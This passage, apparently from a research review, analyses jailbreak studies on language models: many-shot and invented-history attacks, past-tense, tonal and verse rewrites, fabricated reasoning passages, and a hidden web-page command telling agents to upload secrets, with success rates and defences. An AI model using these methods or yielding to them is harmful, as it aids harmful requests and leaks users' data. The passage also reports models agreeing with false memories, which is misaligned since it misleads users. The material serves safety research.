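In the Claude experiments, adding examples also made the input longer, so either could have weakened the model's refusals. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested the two separately by putting different numbers of examples into inputs of the same length. Success depended mainly on length, rising sharply near 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding more examples changed only the length at which the rise began. This makes in-context learning a less complete explanation than the 2024 results suggested, but length alone doesn't explain why the subject matter of the examples made a large difference in those earlier tests.

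Ackerman and Panickssery tested what happens when a provider removes role markers from user text. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.) They assumed that an attacker would replace the missing markers with made-up ones, and compared real and made-up markers on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model was highly vulnerable when the markers were real and the history was as long as would fit, which was 48 exchanges in most tests. With made-up markers, the jailbreaks stopped working in three of the four sets of requests.

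By contrast, Anil and colleagues had found that translating the role labels, swapping them, or using "Question" and "Answer" instead hardly changed how fast Claude 2.0 learned from the examples, and seemed to make the attack more effective. They ran this comparison only on the insult task and measured probabilities instead of counting harmful replies, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that some models, but not others, will treat a long transcript with improvised labels much like real history.

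The two studies also disagree about training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. This sharply reduced what the model learned from further harmful examples and almost eliminated successful jailbreaks at the longest length tested. The model also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. But their inputs were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and they projected that jailbreaks on one set of requests would begin again at around 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. Training may therefore only have made jailbreaks require longer conversations than the study tested.

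### A transcript inside one message

Wei, Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker who can only type into the message box. They simulated this attacker through an API by changing only the text of a single user message.

The researchers first measured whether a model treats a pasted exchange as a real one. Each test contained a genuine exchange followed by a user message with an invented exchange inside it. They then asked the model to repeat its most recent reply and checked which of the two it gave. With the best labels an automatic search found, eight models gave the invented reply in 82 to 99 percent of tests. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed exchanges that a model couldn't repeat even when they used its real role markers.

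Labels that worked on one model sometimes failed almost completely on another. Vicuna-13B gave the invented reply in 97 percent of tests when the labels came from its own format, but in only 1 percent when they came from Llama-2's format. In a pasted version of the stereotype experiment, replacing the labels with blank spaces removed most of the effect on every model except Vicuna-13B. A user who copies only the words of an old conversation may therefore leave out the labels that make a model treat those words as history.

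The researchers next combined three jailbreak methods with an invented reply in which the assistant agreed to help. The methods were giving a crude command to ignore all instructions, using AIM (the prompt with the most votes on JailbreakChat), and replacing sensitive words with neutral symbols. The researchers tested at least 100 harmful requests for each combination and counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

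| Model | Crude command | With invented agreement | AIM | With invented agreement | Word replacement | With invented agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 2% | 97% | 97% | 62% | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 66% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 85% |
| InternLM-7B | 1% | 83% | 73% | 85% | 95% | 98% |

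Invented agreement greatly increased the crude command's success rate on Vicuna and InternLM but did not help on Llama or Gemma. It added 10 to 13 percentage points to AIM's success rate on three models and nothing on the other two. Where word replacement already worked, it added 3 to 25 points. The researchers' highest success rates, which reach 100 percent on some models, come from combining invented agreement with other methods, so they don't measure the effect of a false history alone. Counting refusal phrases also overstates success, because a reply can contain none and still be off topic. When GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, the rates were up to 15 points lower.

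Pasting in more of the old conversation could backfire. When the researchers added examples of harmful answers to the invented agreement, the crude command's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 66 to 37 percent. They suspect the harmful material in the examples triggered the refusals. Someone who pastes a complete forbidden answer to get another one runs the same risk.

The researchers also compared invented history with openly asking the model to continue a fictional conversation. Vicuna-13B complied with 77 percent of the openly fictional requests and 92 percent of those with a false history. ChatGLM2-6B complied with 39 and 91 percent, respectively. InternLM complied more often with the openly fictional requests, at 82 percent compared with 73 percent for false history. On most of the models tested, the attack therefore worked better when the model took the earlier turns for its own.

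Meng, Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models in *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025). One of their two methods invents the beginning of a compliant reply and asks the model to continue it. The idea is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that seems to have passed that point is less likely to refuse. The other method delays the harmful answer and disguises it with word substitutions. They report success on 89 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench with Llama-3.1-8B and 82 percent with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

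Both figures are based on up to ten queries per request, and the researchers reworded the prompt between queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, an 82 percent success rate after ten queries would mean about 16 percent for each. The figures show that invented history still worked on a leading company's 2024 model when an attacker combined it with other techniques and kept trying. They are poor evidence about the models people use in late 2026, and they don't give the success rate of a single pasted conversation.

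### "You told me this before"

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots with a memory of earlier chats were worse at spotting false claims about the past than chatbots without one, even though they had a record to consult.

The test uses long, multi-session, two-person conversations, with 20 speakers in total. One speaker in each conversation is treated as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model wrote plausible but false versions of the users' memories, then questions that assumed these versions were true. People checked the 200 resulting items. Another language model scored each reply from 0 for fully accepting the false memory to 100 for fully rejecting it. The table shows average scores, not percentages of replies, for each model without memory and with four different memory systems.

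| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 22 to 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 14 to 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 17 to 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 19 to 26 |

Three of the four models scored poorly even without memory. They were much better at rejecting false statements of fact. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 92 on these when it had no memory. A model can check a factual statement against what it learned in training, but its training doesn't cover a user's private past, and agreeing is the easy way to keep the conversation going.

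Hu and colleagues suggest why memory makes this worse. Across the whole benchmark, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The memory systems also tended to return loosely related notes when they had nothing relevant. These notes may seem to confirm a false memory, although the researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

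These results measure agreement with false memories, and none of the items asked for content that a model would normally refuse. A model can accept a false past and still refuse a harmful request. In experiments by Wei, Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B repeated an invented reply as its own in 92 percent of tests with the best labels from the automatic search, but complied with only 1 percent of harmful requests when they added invented agreement to the crude command. A chatbot that says "yes, I told you that" is agreeing with a claim about the past. It may never have given the earlier answer, and it may not give it now.

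### From the laboratory to a chat window

Someone who pastes one old exchange into ChatGPT differs from these attackers in two ways. The first is that they have less control over role tags. Anil and colleagues say that the basic form of their method needs an API, because ChatGPT and Claude's website don't let users insert false turns into the history. Their results with changed labels suggest that this is a smaller obstacle, since a user can type labels into a message. Meng and colleagues argue that an attacker can even insert real role markers through a web page, but only if they know the model's format and the service lets the markers through. They consider services built on open models more exposed, because the formats are public and changing them can hurt performance. When they switched Gemma-2-2B to another model's format, its score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 41.2 to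 28.8.

The second difference is the number of exchanges. GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests after one invented exchange and with 1 percent after five. Five exchanges also failed on Claude 2.0, and Ackerman and Panickssery found four generally ineffective on Llama-3.1-8B. These tests gave the attacker at least as much control over the history as a chat user has. An ordinary paste of one or two exchanges should therefore do little by itself against a model with reasonable safety training, though it may work on a weaker one. A bare claim gives the model even less to imitate. If a short paste does succeed on a well-trained model, the cause is more likely to be the original prompt inside it, or chance, than the old answer.

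Providers can remove their own role markers from user messages, or reject messages that contain them, before the model sees them. In 2024, OpenAI's API rejected some of these messages. When Wei, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's own markers against GPT-3.5, 61 percent of their requests succeeded, and the API rejected most of the others. The researchers then found other labels that the filter missed. They recommend looking for the pattern of alternating turns instead of particular markers. However, a strict filter of this kind would also block many harmless messages, because many people paste conversations for innocent reasons, such as asking for a summary.

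The provider of a chat website can build the history from its own records instead of using the user's version. If its API accepts history from developers, it could compare the assistant turns it receives with the replies its model produced. A mismatch wouldn't prove an attack, since developers also shorten old conversations and write examples to teach a model a task. Providers can also check the model's new reply, however the false history got in, but Wei, Zhao and colleagues warn that replies with sensitive words replaced by symbols may get past that check too.

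## Experiments that change the style of a request and keep its meaning

People who imitate a successful prompt usually copy its style for their own request, which the model might have answered anyway. To measure the effect of style, researchers write the same request in several styles, send every version to the same model and have the same grader judge the replies. For example, they could ask how to get red wine out of a carpet in a brisk sentence, an anxious one and a sonnet. If the model kept answering sonnets and refusing brisk sentences across hundreds of requests, style would be the likely cause.

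A comparison of styles is fair only if every style gets the same number of tries, because the best of several versions will usually do better than a single version even when style has no effect. The versions must also have the same meaning, and rewriting a sentence can easily change its meaning slightly.

### From the present tense to the past

Changing the tense is one of the smallest style changes that researchers have tried. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the request as a success if at least one version drew a harmful reply. GPT-4 graded the replies, and Llama-3-70B graded them again with instructions to count only replies with specific details. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repeated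 the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, for models that providers have since replaced.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, best of 20 | Past tense, second grader | Future tense, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

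The rise from 1 to 88 percent on GPT-4o compares a direct request with the best of 20 rewrites. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also report that the first rewrite alone succeeded 57 percent of the time, so a user who tried it once in 2024 had a better than even chance. The like-for-like effect of changing the wording is therefore a rise from 1 to 57 percent, which is most of the gain on this model. Further rewrites added the other 31 points.

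The method's success varied widely with the subject of the request. On most models it worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suspect that requests in the second group contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes. The method also worked less well on very specific requests, and best where general knowledge was enough.

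OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, complied with 84 and 78 percent of requests within 20 reworded versions, though the second grader put both figures at 50 percent. Many of the replies were vaguer than those of earlier models, for example giving general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. A filter that OpenAI had put in front of these models blocked 78 percent of the direct requests but only 27 percent of the past-tense ones. The rewording made both the filter and the models' refusal training less effective, although the researchers had not tried to get past the filter.

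### Eleven tones of voice

Users who copy the style of an old conversation are more likely to copy its tone than its tense. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail and 156 from JailbreakHub, the set of shared prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered.

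The researchers applied each tone in two ways. A *template* leaves the request unchanged and puts a fixed sentence or two in the chosen tone around it. For a *free rewrite*, GPT-4.1 reworded the whole request, with instructions to keep the meaning. They sent the results to 16 models, mostly small and medium-sized open ones, along with GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They set the temperature to 0, so chance played almost no part in the replies. GPT-4.1 then labelled each reply ethical or unethical.

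Panda and Rai report that changing a request's style raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points. That figure comes from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, which gave unethical replies to 7 percent of the HarmBench requests in their original wording and 64.5 percent with free rewrites. Averages over all 16 models, calculated from the paper's figures, are lower but still large.

| Collection | Original wording | Templates | Free rewrites | A single tone, average | A single tone, range |
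|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% | 7% | 2% to 14% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% | 11% | 10% to 13% |

The last two columns seem to contradict the two before them. If no single tone succeeded with more than 14 percent of the HarmBench requests, free rewrites in those same tones can't have succeeded with 36 percent, unless the two figures measure different things.

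### One version against eleven

Panda and Rai don't state how their main table combines the eleven versions of a request, but it almost certainly counts a request as broken if any version succeeds. Every HarmBench rate in the table ends in .0 or .5, as it would if each of 200 requests counted once and was worth half a percentage point. A rate over all 2,200 styled replies would rarely end that way. If Panda and Rai had instead picked one tone for each request, the table's rates would be close to the single-tone rates, but they are several times higher. In discussing the gains, Panda and Rai also write that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards. If this reading is right, each request had eleven chances to succeed when styled, compared with one in its original wording.

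The single-tone rates are therefore the relevant ones for a user who chooses one tone and tries it once. On HarmBench, only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones succeeded more often than the original wording, at 12 to 14 percent compared with 10 percent. The other eight did worse, and threats and scolding succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates cover templates, free rewrites or both. If they cover both equally, free rewrites in a single tone could have averaged at most about 13 percent, only slightly above the rate for the original wording.

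Tone also changed which requests succeeded. With fearful wording, 9.7 percent of HarmBench requests went from failing to getting an unethical reply, while about 7 percent went from succeeding to failing. A user whose plain request had just been refused had about an 11 percent chance of success with fearful wording and a 1 percent chance with a threat. Trying all eleven tones in free rewrites raised the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded to more than a third.

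That third doesn't measure the effect of tone either. Eleven neutral paraphrases of a request would also give a model eleven chances to comply, and Panda and Rai didn't test any. The future-tense experiment was roughly such a control. It used the same rewriting model and the same 20 tries as the past-tense experiment, and the success rate against GPT-4o still rose from 1 to 61 percent. Simply trying several wordings may account for a good part of the gain from the eleven tones.

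The JailbreakHub results are harder to explain. The original wording succeeded 32 percent of the time and no single tone succeeded more than 13 percent of the time, so on average every tone made the model much safer. Many texts in that collection are complete jailbreaks. If the sample included some of them, GPT-4.1 may have removed the jailbreak when it reworded them, because it was instructed to keep its versions short. That would not explain a low success rate for templates, which leave the text intact.

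### Rewriting the request neutrally

If tone helps a request past a model's training, a provider could remove the tone before the model sees the message. Panda and Rai tried this by having GPT-4.1 restate each free rewrite in neutral language before sending it to the 16 models. The average success rate fell from 36 to 11 percent on HarmBench, from 29 to 8 percent on MultiJail and from 49 to 6 percent on JailbreakHub. Ye and colleagues did something similar with fabricated reasoning.

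The drop does not show as clearly as Panda and Rai believe that style, rather than paraphrasing in general, caused much of the success. Eleven versions that differ mainly in tone become nearly the same sentence when the tone is removed, and at a temperature of 0 a model will give nearly the same reply to all of them. The attacker therefore loses most of the extra tries as well as the style. On JailbreakHub, the neutral versions also succeeded far less often than the original requests (6 percent compared with 32), so the rewriting must have removed more than the tone that Panda and Rai had added.

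Neutralising the style of requests returned the compliance rate on HarmBench almost exactly to that of the original wording, but it can't compensate for a model that answers plain harmful requests. Cohere's Command R+ complied with 25.5 percent of the plain requests and 26 percent of the neutralised ones.

The test also included no harmless requests, so it did not measure how the rewriting would affect ordinary users. Tone often carries information, and a chatbot might reasonably answer a frightened person's question about a medicine differently from a student's. No one tried to write requests that would still get past the chatbot after rewriting. GPT-4.1 wrote the styled versions, neutralised them and graded the replies, and a model may be unusually good at undoing its own work. A provider would also have to run a second model on every message.

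### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 harmful requests from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse. They sent every request to 25 models once in prose and once in verse, which avoided the problem of unequal tries. Three openly available models graded the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The 25 tested models were much newer than those in the tense study and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

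| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

These are the strongest figures for a single try on models from 2025. They also show that the effect depends heavily on who trained the model, although Bisconti and colleagues call the method universal. Rewriting requests in verse raised the share of harmful replies from 3 to 55 percent for Qwen3-Max but only from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful replies to verse than to prose. The increase of "up to 18 times" in the paper's abstract fits the Qwen3-Max result. The increase across all models was about fivefold.

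Their other headline figure, 62 percent, is weaker evidence. It comes from 20 poems the team wrote by hand, and the paper gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. The team labels the poems "Top 20" in the results table, which suggests that it chose them from a larger number. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the Claude models on these poems, with 45 to 55 percent in the text and 10, 35 and 45 percent in the table.

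The grading makes the exact size of the effect somewhat uncertain. All three grading models were also among the 25 tested, and one of them had written the verse. The grading rules also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply contained little usable information. But both problems affect prose and verse alike, and they are very unlikely to have created a 35-point difference where none existed.

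### Asking for a list or a news story

Style can mean the form of the answer as well as the way a request sounds. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the first four words set the form and the last two give the subject. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) noticed that the standard collections of harmful requests are full of such phrases, and asked how much of the measured success rate is due to them. They define *ASR inflation* as the rise in attack success rate (ASR) when the style phrase is added to the harmful subject.

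GPT-4o cut each request down to its core, using only words already in the request. A second program checked that the meaning had survived, and the 4 percent of requests that contained nothing to cut were dropped. This left 2,134 pairs from seven collections. Of the 36 models tested, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core. Mistral's models showed the largest rise, while Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma showed little rise or even a fall. Neither the size of a model nor its release date made a significant difference. Two other grading models produced much the same pattern.

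A smaller experiment gives a better measure of how much style matters than a count of affected models. Xiao and colleagues took 50 harmful subjects and tested each with six styles, one at a time. Averaged over the 36 models, asking for a list raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, code by 3.5, a legal document by 5, a poem by 10, a news story by 13 and an answer in Shakespearean English by 29. Asking for a legal document made only 16 of the 36 models more compliant, compared with 31 for Shakespearean English.

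The poem figure is much lower than the figure for verse in the previous experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Bisconti and colleagues wrote the request as a poem, whereas Xiao and colleagues asked the chatbot to answer with a poem.

### Why a familiar style can weaken refusals

The most likely shared cause is that requests in these styles differ from those in a model's safety training. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on 50 other requests.

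| Share of refusals in the extra training | Past-tense success, best of 20 | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A developer can therefore easily fix a particular weakness once somebody has found it, but doing so may make the model refuse harmless questions. The fix also doesn't protect against styles that nobody has thought of yet.

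Training on harmless data can make a model easier to jailbreak with certain styles of request. Xiao and colleagues checked how often style phrases appeared in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose data are public, and found that the phrases that made jailbreaks more successful were more common than those that didn't. Perhaps those phrases appeared in so many harmless requests that the model learned to treat them as a sign that a request is harmless.

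Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem, and then sent it harmful requests in several styles. Every kind of extra training made the model less safe, most of all when the harmful request had the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions without a phrase that set the style reduced the effect. Putting the phrase at the end of the request instead of the beginning made little difference.

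After training on one phrase that asks for a list, the model was also more compliant with harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. The increase was much smaller when the harmful request shared only the opening word with the training data and didn't ask for a list. This gives some support to the idea that imitating a style can work without copying its words, but only for styles that a particular model has seen many times in harmless use. Chatbot users have no way of knowing which styles those are.

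Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, uses the same mechanism to strengthen refusals. When developers train a model on thousands of instructions in one style, they add 50 examples of harmful requests in that style, each with a proper refusal. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate of harmful requests in the matching style rose or fell after training on 10,000 instructions.

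| Model and style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, poem | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal document | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, poem | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, legal document | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

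SafeStyle was the safest of seven approaches in all but one of 24 comparisons, and ranked fourth for the quality of ordinary answers. Its advantage was much smaller on two public training sets with a natural mixture of styles. On one of them, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose by 41.6 points without safety examples, but fell by 3.7 with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle.

The method suits a company that adapts a model to one kind of work, such as drafting legal documents, because the company knows which style it is training on. The provider of a general chatbot has to prepare for all styles. In another test, models trained with SafeStyle on news stories or legal documents also became slightly safer in other styles, by one or two points on average.

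### Newer models

The newest systems in these four studies date from 2025. The evidence on style is thinner for 2026 models, but it suggests greater resistance, at least at one company. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 withstood changes of framing well but were more vulnerable to programs that repeatedly revise a prompt based on the replies. This agrees with the low rates for Claude models in the verse study, but it offers little guidance about other providers, whose models differed widely a year earlier.

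### Did the meaning stay the same?

A sceptic could accept these numbers but deny that style caused them, because changing the style of a request may also change what the user seems to want. A question about how people did something in the past is about history, and many good answers are harmless. An anxious request suggests that the user is worried, and a poem suggests that the user is writing for fun. The model may be responding to this apparent purpose, as it is supposed to do.

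Andriushchenko and Flammarion's grading partly answers this objection. They judged each reply against the original harmful request, so a reply should have counted as a success only if it supplied what that request asked for, rather than a harmless history lesson. The grading doesn't establish that the tense was responsible, however. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of past-tense requests to models that handle images as well as text, compared free rewriting with a simple program that only substitutes verbs, and the program succeeded much less often. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how a free rewrite reframes the request, with the tense as only one part of it.

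Panda and Rai's templates add sentences to a request but keep every word of it. They raised the average success rate on HarmBench from 10 to 20 percent, though the templates got eleven tries and the original requests got one. The added sentences also give the model information about the person asking. Rewriting the requests freely raised the rate to 36 percent, which Panda and Rai think is because the rewrites sound more like natural speech. The rewrites may instead have worked better because they softened the request. Some of the published examples turn a demand into a hypothetical question, and the paper reports no check that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

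This objection applies more strongly to the verse study. Bisconti and colleagues checked only that each poem still belonged to the same category of harm, which is a loose test, and they concede that verse unavoidably changes the meaning somewhat. They also suggest that small models refused more often because they couldn't work out what the metaphors meant. If so, the poems hid the request as well as restyling it. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) analyzed such poems and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for success. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that used stories, explains its results by style, fictional framing and conflicting goals acting together, so it is hard to credit style alone.

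Xiao and colleagues have the tightest control over wording, since they only delete words or add a fixed phrase. But deletion can change a request's meaning. In one of their published examples, about a drug trial without consent, the shortened version no longer mentions that the patients are undiagnosed. Deletion can also leave a bare phrase that isn't quite a request. A model given only the name of something dangerous may reply with a definition, which a grader will pass as safe, so part of the measured rise may come from telling the model what to do. Their experiment with six added styles has a related weakness, because asking for a news story about a crime is different from asking for instructions for committing it. They did inspect 100 of their shortened requests by hand, while none of the other three studies reports having people check whether its rewrites still asked for the same thing.

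## Measurements of how models judge who wrote a text

A change of style may get past a refusal because the new wording makes the request look more innocent, or because the model treats the text as if it came from a source with more authority than a user. The model's replies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Ye and colleagues tested the second, first with an attack that should work only if a model mistakes the source of the text, then by measuring how models represent the source internally.

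### Fabricated reasoning

Training teaches reasoning models to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning. A passage that a model mistook for its own reasoning would therefore influence it more than anything a user could openly argue. Ye and colleagues fabricated such passages, each concluding that the model was allowed to help, and added one to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. They put the request and the passage together in a single user message, under a user tag. They tried each request once, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the replies. A reply that addressed the subject in a harmless way counted as a failed jailbreak.

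Six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4 percent of the plain requests, and OpenAI reports similarly low rates for standard jailbreaks. With the fabricated reasoning added, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80 percent of the requests, and the three sizes of GPT-5 complied with 17 to 52 percent. The attack also worked on models from three other developers, succeeding on 92 percent of requests to GLM-4.6, 84 percent to Kimi-K2 and 74 percent to MiniMax-M2.

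These are very high rates for a single attempt. However, Ye and colleagues tested the closed models through an API without system instructions, so people using ChatGPT might have seen different results. The attack also dates from late 2025, when the team devised it for an OpenAI contest to find faults in models and won.

A similar test used AI agents, which had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in at most 2 percent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26 percent. With fabricated reasoning added, the command worked in 56 to 70 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

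### Was it the argument or the style?

Ye and colleagues then ran two *ablations*, experiments that change one part of the setup to see whether the effect depends on it. The first replaced the plausible reason for helping in the fabricated reasoning with an absurd one, for example that the user owned a lucky coin. The absurd versions succeeded 60 percent of the time and the plausible ones 63 percent. Persuasion is therefore an unlikely explanation, because absurd arguments should have worked much less often than plausible ones.

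The second ablation kept the argument and removed the style. A language model reworded each passage in ordinary prose, under instructions to preserve its content, and the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Neither extra text nor a claim that the request is allowed is therefore enough by itself to produce the higher rate. Each request had one version in the original style and one without it, so the comparison avoids the unequal number of tries that complicated the experiment with eleven tones.

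In a finer version of this test, the researchers changed one stylistic feature at a time. The middle column gives an internal measurement of how much the passage resembles the model's own reasoning.

| What the rewriting changed | Reasoning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
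| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates equal the paper's averages for all the models, and elsewhere it reports a rate above 80 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact values. Even so, replacing one two-word phrase, a change most readers wouldn't notice, lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points.

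### How a role probe works

The reasoning scores come from a *role probe*, a small classifier that uses only the model's internal state to estimate which role tag surrounds a token. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's *hidden state*, which reflects the token and everything before it, including the tags.

The obvious way to build a probe would be to train it on real conversations, but there the tags and the style nearly always agree. Text under a user tag usually sounds like a user, so the classifier could learn to recognise questions and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

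1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, that didn't come from chatbot conversations.
2. They copied each passage five times and put the copies under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, which gave 1,250 sequences. Where necessary they added filler text, so that a passage's position in the input didn't reveal its role.
3. They ran all the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of every token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
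4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from the hidden state.
5. They checked the classifier on new web text and then on real conversations, which it had never seen.

"Linear" means that the classifier only multiplies and adds. If *h* is a token's hidden state, and *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the weights and the constant that the classifier has learned for role *r*, the probability it gives to that role is

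*p*ᵣ = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles. This is the formula that turns token scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1, applied to roles instead of words. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability for the user role "Userness". "Reasoning score" and "user score" are plainer names for the same numbers. A reasoning score of 85 percent is the classifier's output for a token and doesn't mean that the model is 85 percent sure of anything.

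### Why a probe trained on tags responds to style

The five copies of each passage had the same words, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden states. If models represented tags and style separately, the probe should detect nothing in text without tags.

Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a conversation about growing tomatoes that included the model's own reasoning. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with a user tag around the whole text. The parts written as reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent without tags and 85 percent under the user tag. Under the user tag, their average user score was 2 percent, even though the tag marked every word as the user's.

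The likely explanation is that a reasoning tag and a reasoning style change the hidden state in the same direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the tag moves a token 2 units in that direction and the style moves it 6. The probe was built on neutral text, where only the tag had an effect, so it classifies a token as reasoning at 2 units. Text in a reasoning style is already at 6 units without a tag. Even if a user tag moved it back by 2, it would be at 4, still above the level the probe classifies as reasoning.

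Without tags, the probe still gave the user's messages an average user score of 75 percent and the chatbot's replies an average assistant score of 92 percent. The probe must divide 100 percent among a few roles even when the text is unfamiliar, but accidental scores wouldn't sort a whole conversation correctly.

The researchers next tested four openly available models on 200 real conversations. They put the users' messages first under user tags and then under tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

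| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 88% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 85% | 10% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88% | 79% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84% | 76% | 20% |

If the tags had determined the scores, the middle column would be near zero and the last near 100. The tag had even less effect on text in the style of the models' own replies, which had assistant scores of 85 to 98 percent under tool tags.

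In the tomato conversation, the chatbot's replies still had an assistant score of 92 percent when placed inside a user message. A model may therefore represent a pasted reply much like text it has just written. Yet in the experiments with invented history, one or two earlier exchanges rarely got a well-trained model to comply, so a model can represent a pasted reply as its own and still refuse the next request.

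Imitating another user's prompt doesn't cause role confusion, because text that sounds like a user and appears under a user tag already has the role it sounds like. Role confusion helps an attacker only when the text imitates a source with more authority. The most trusted kind of text is the model's raw reasoning, which copied conversations seldom include because most chat products hide it.

For system instructions, by contrast, position mattered more than the tag on gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a genuine, correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. That message had a system score of about 5 percent, while untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100 percent. A user on this model may therefore gain little by writing like a system message halfway through a chat. The researchers left other models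 to future work.

They also used these scores to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted. On 160 prompts, the ratio of system to user scores reached an *AUROC* of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on prompt length reached 0.59.

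### From internal scores to successful attacks

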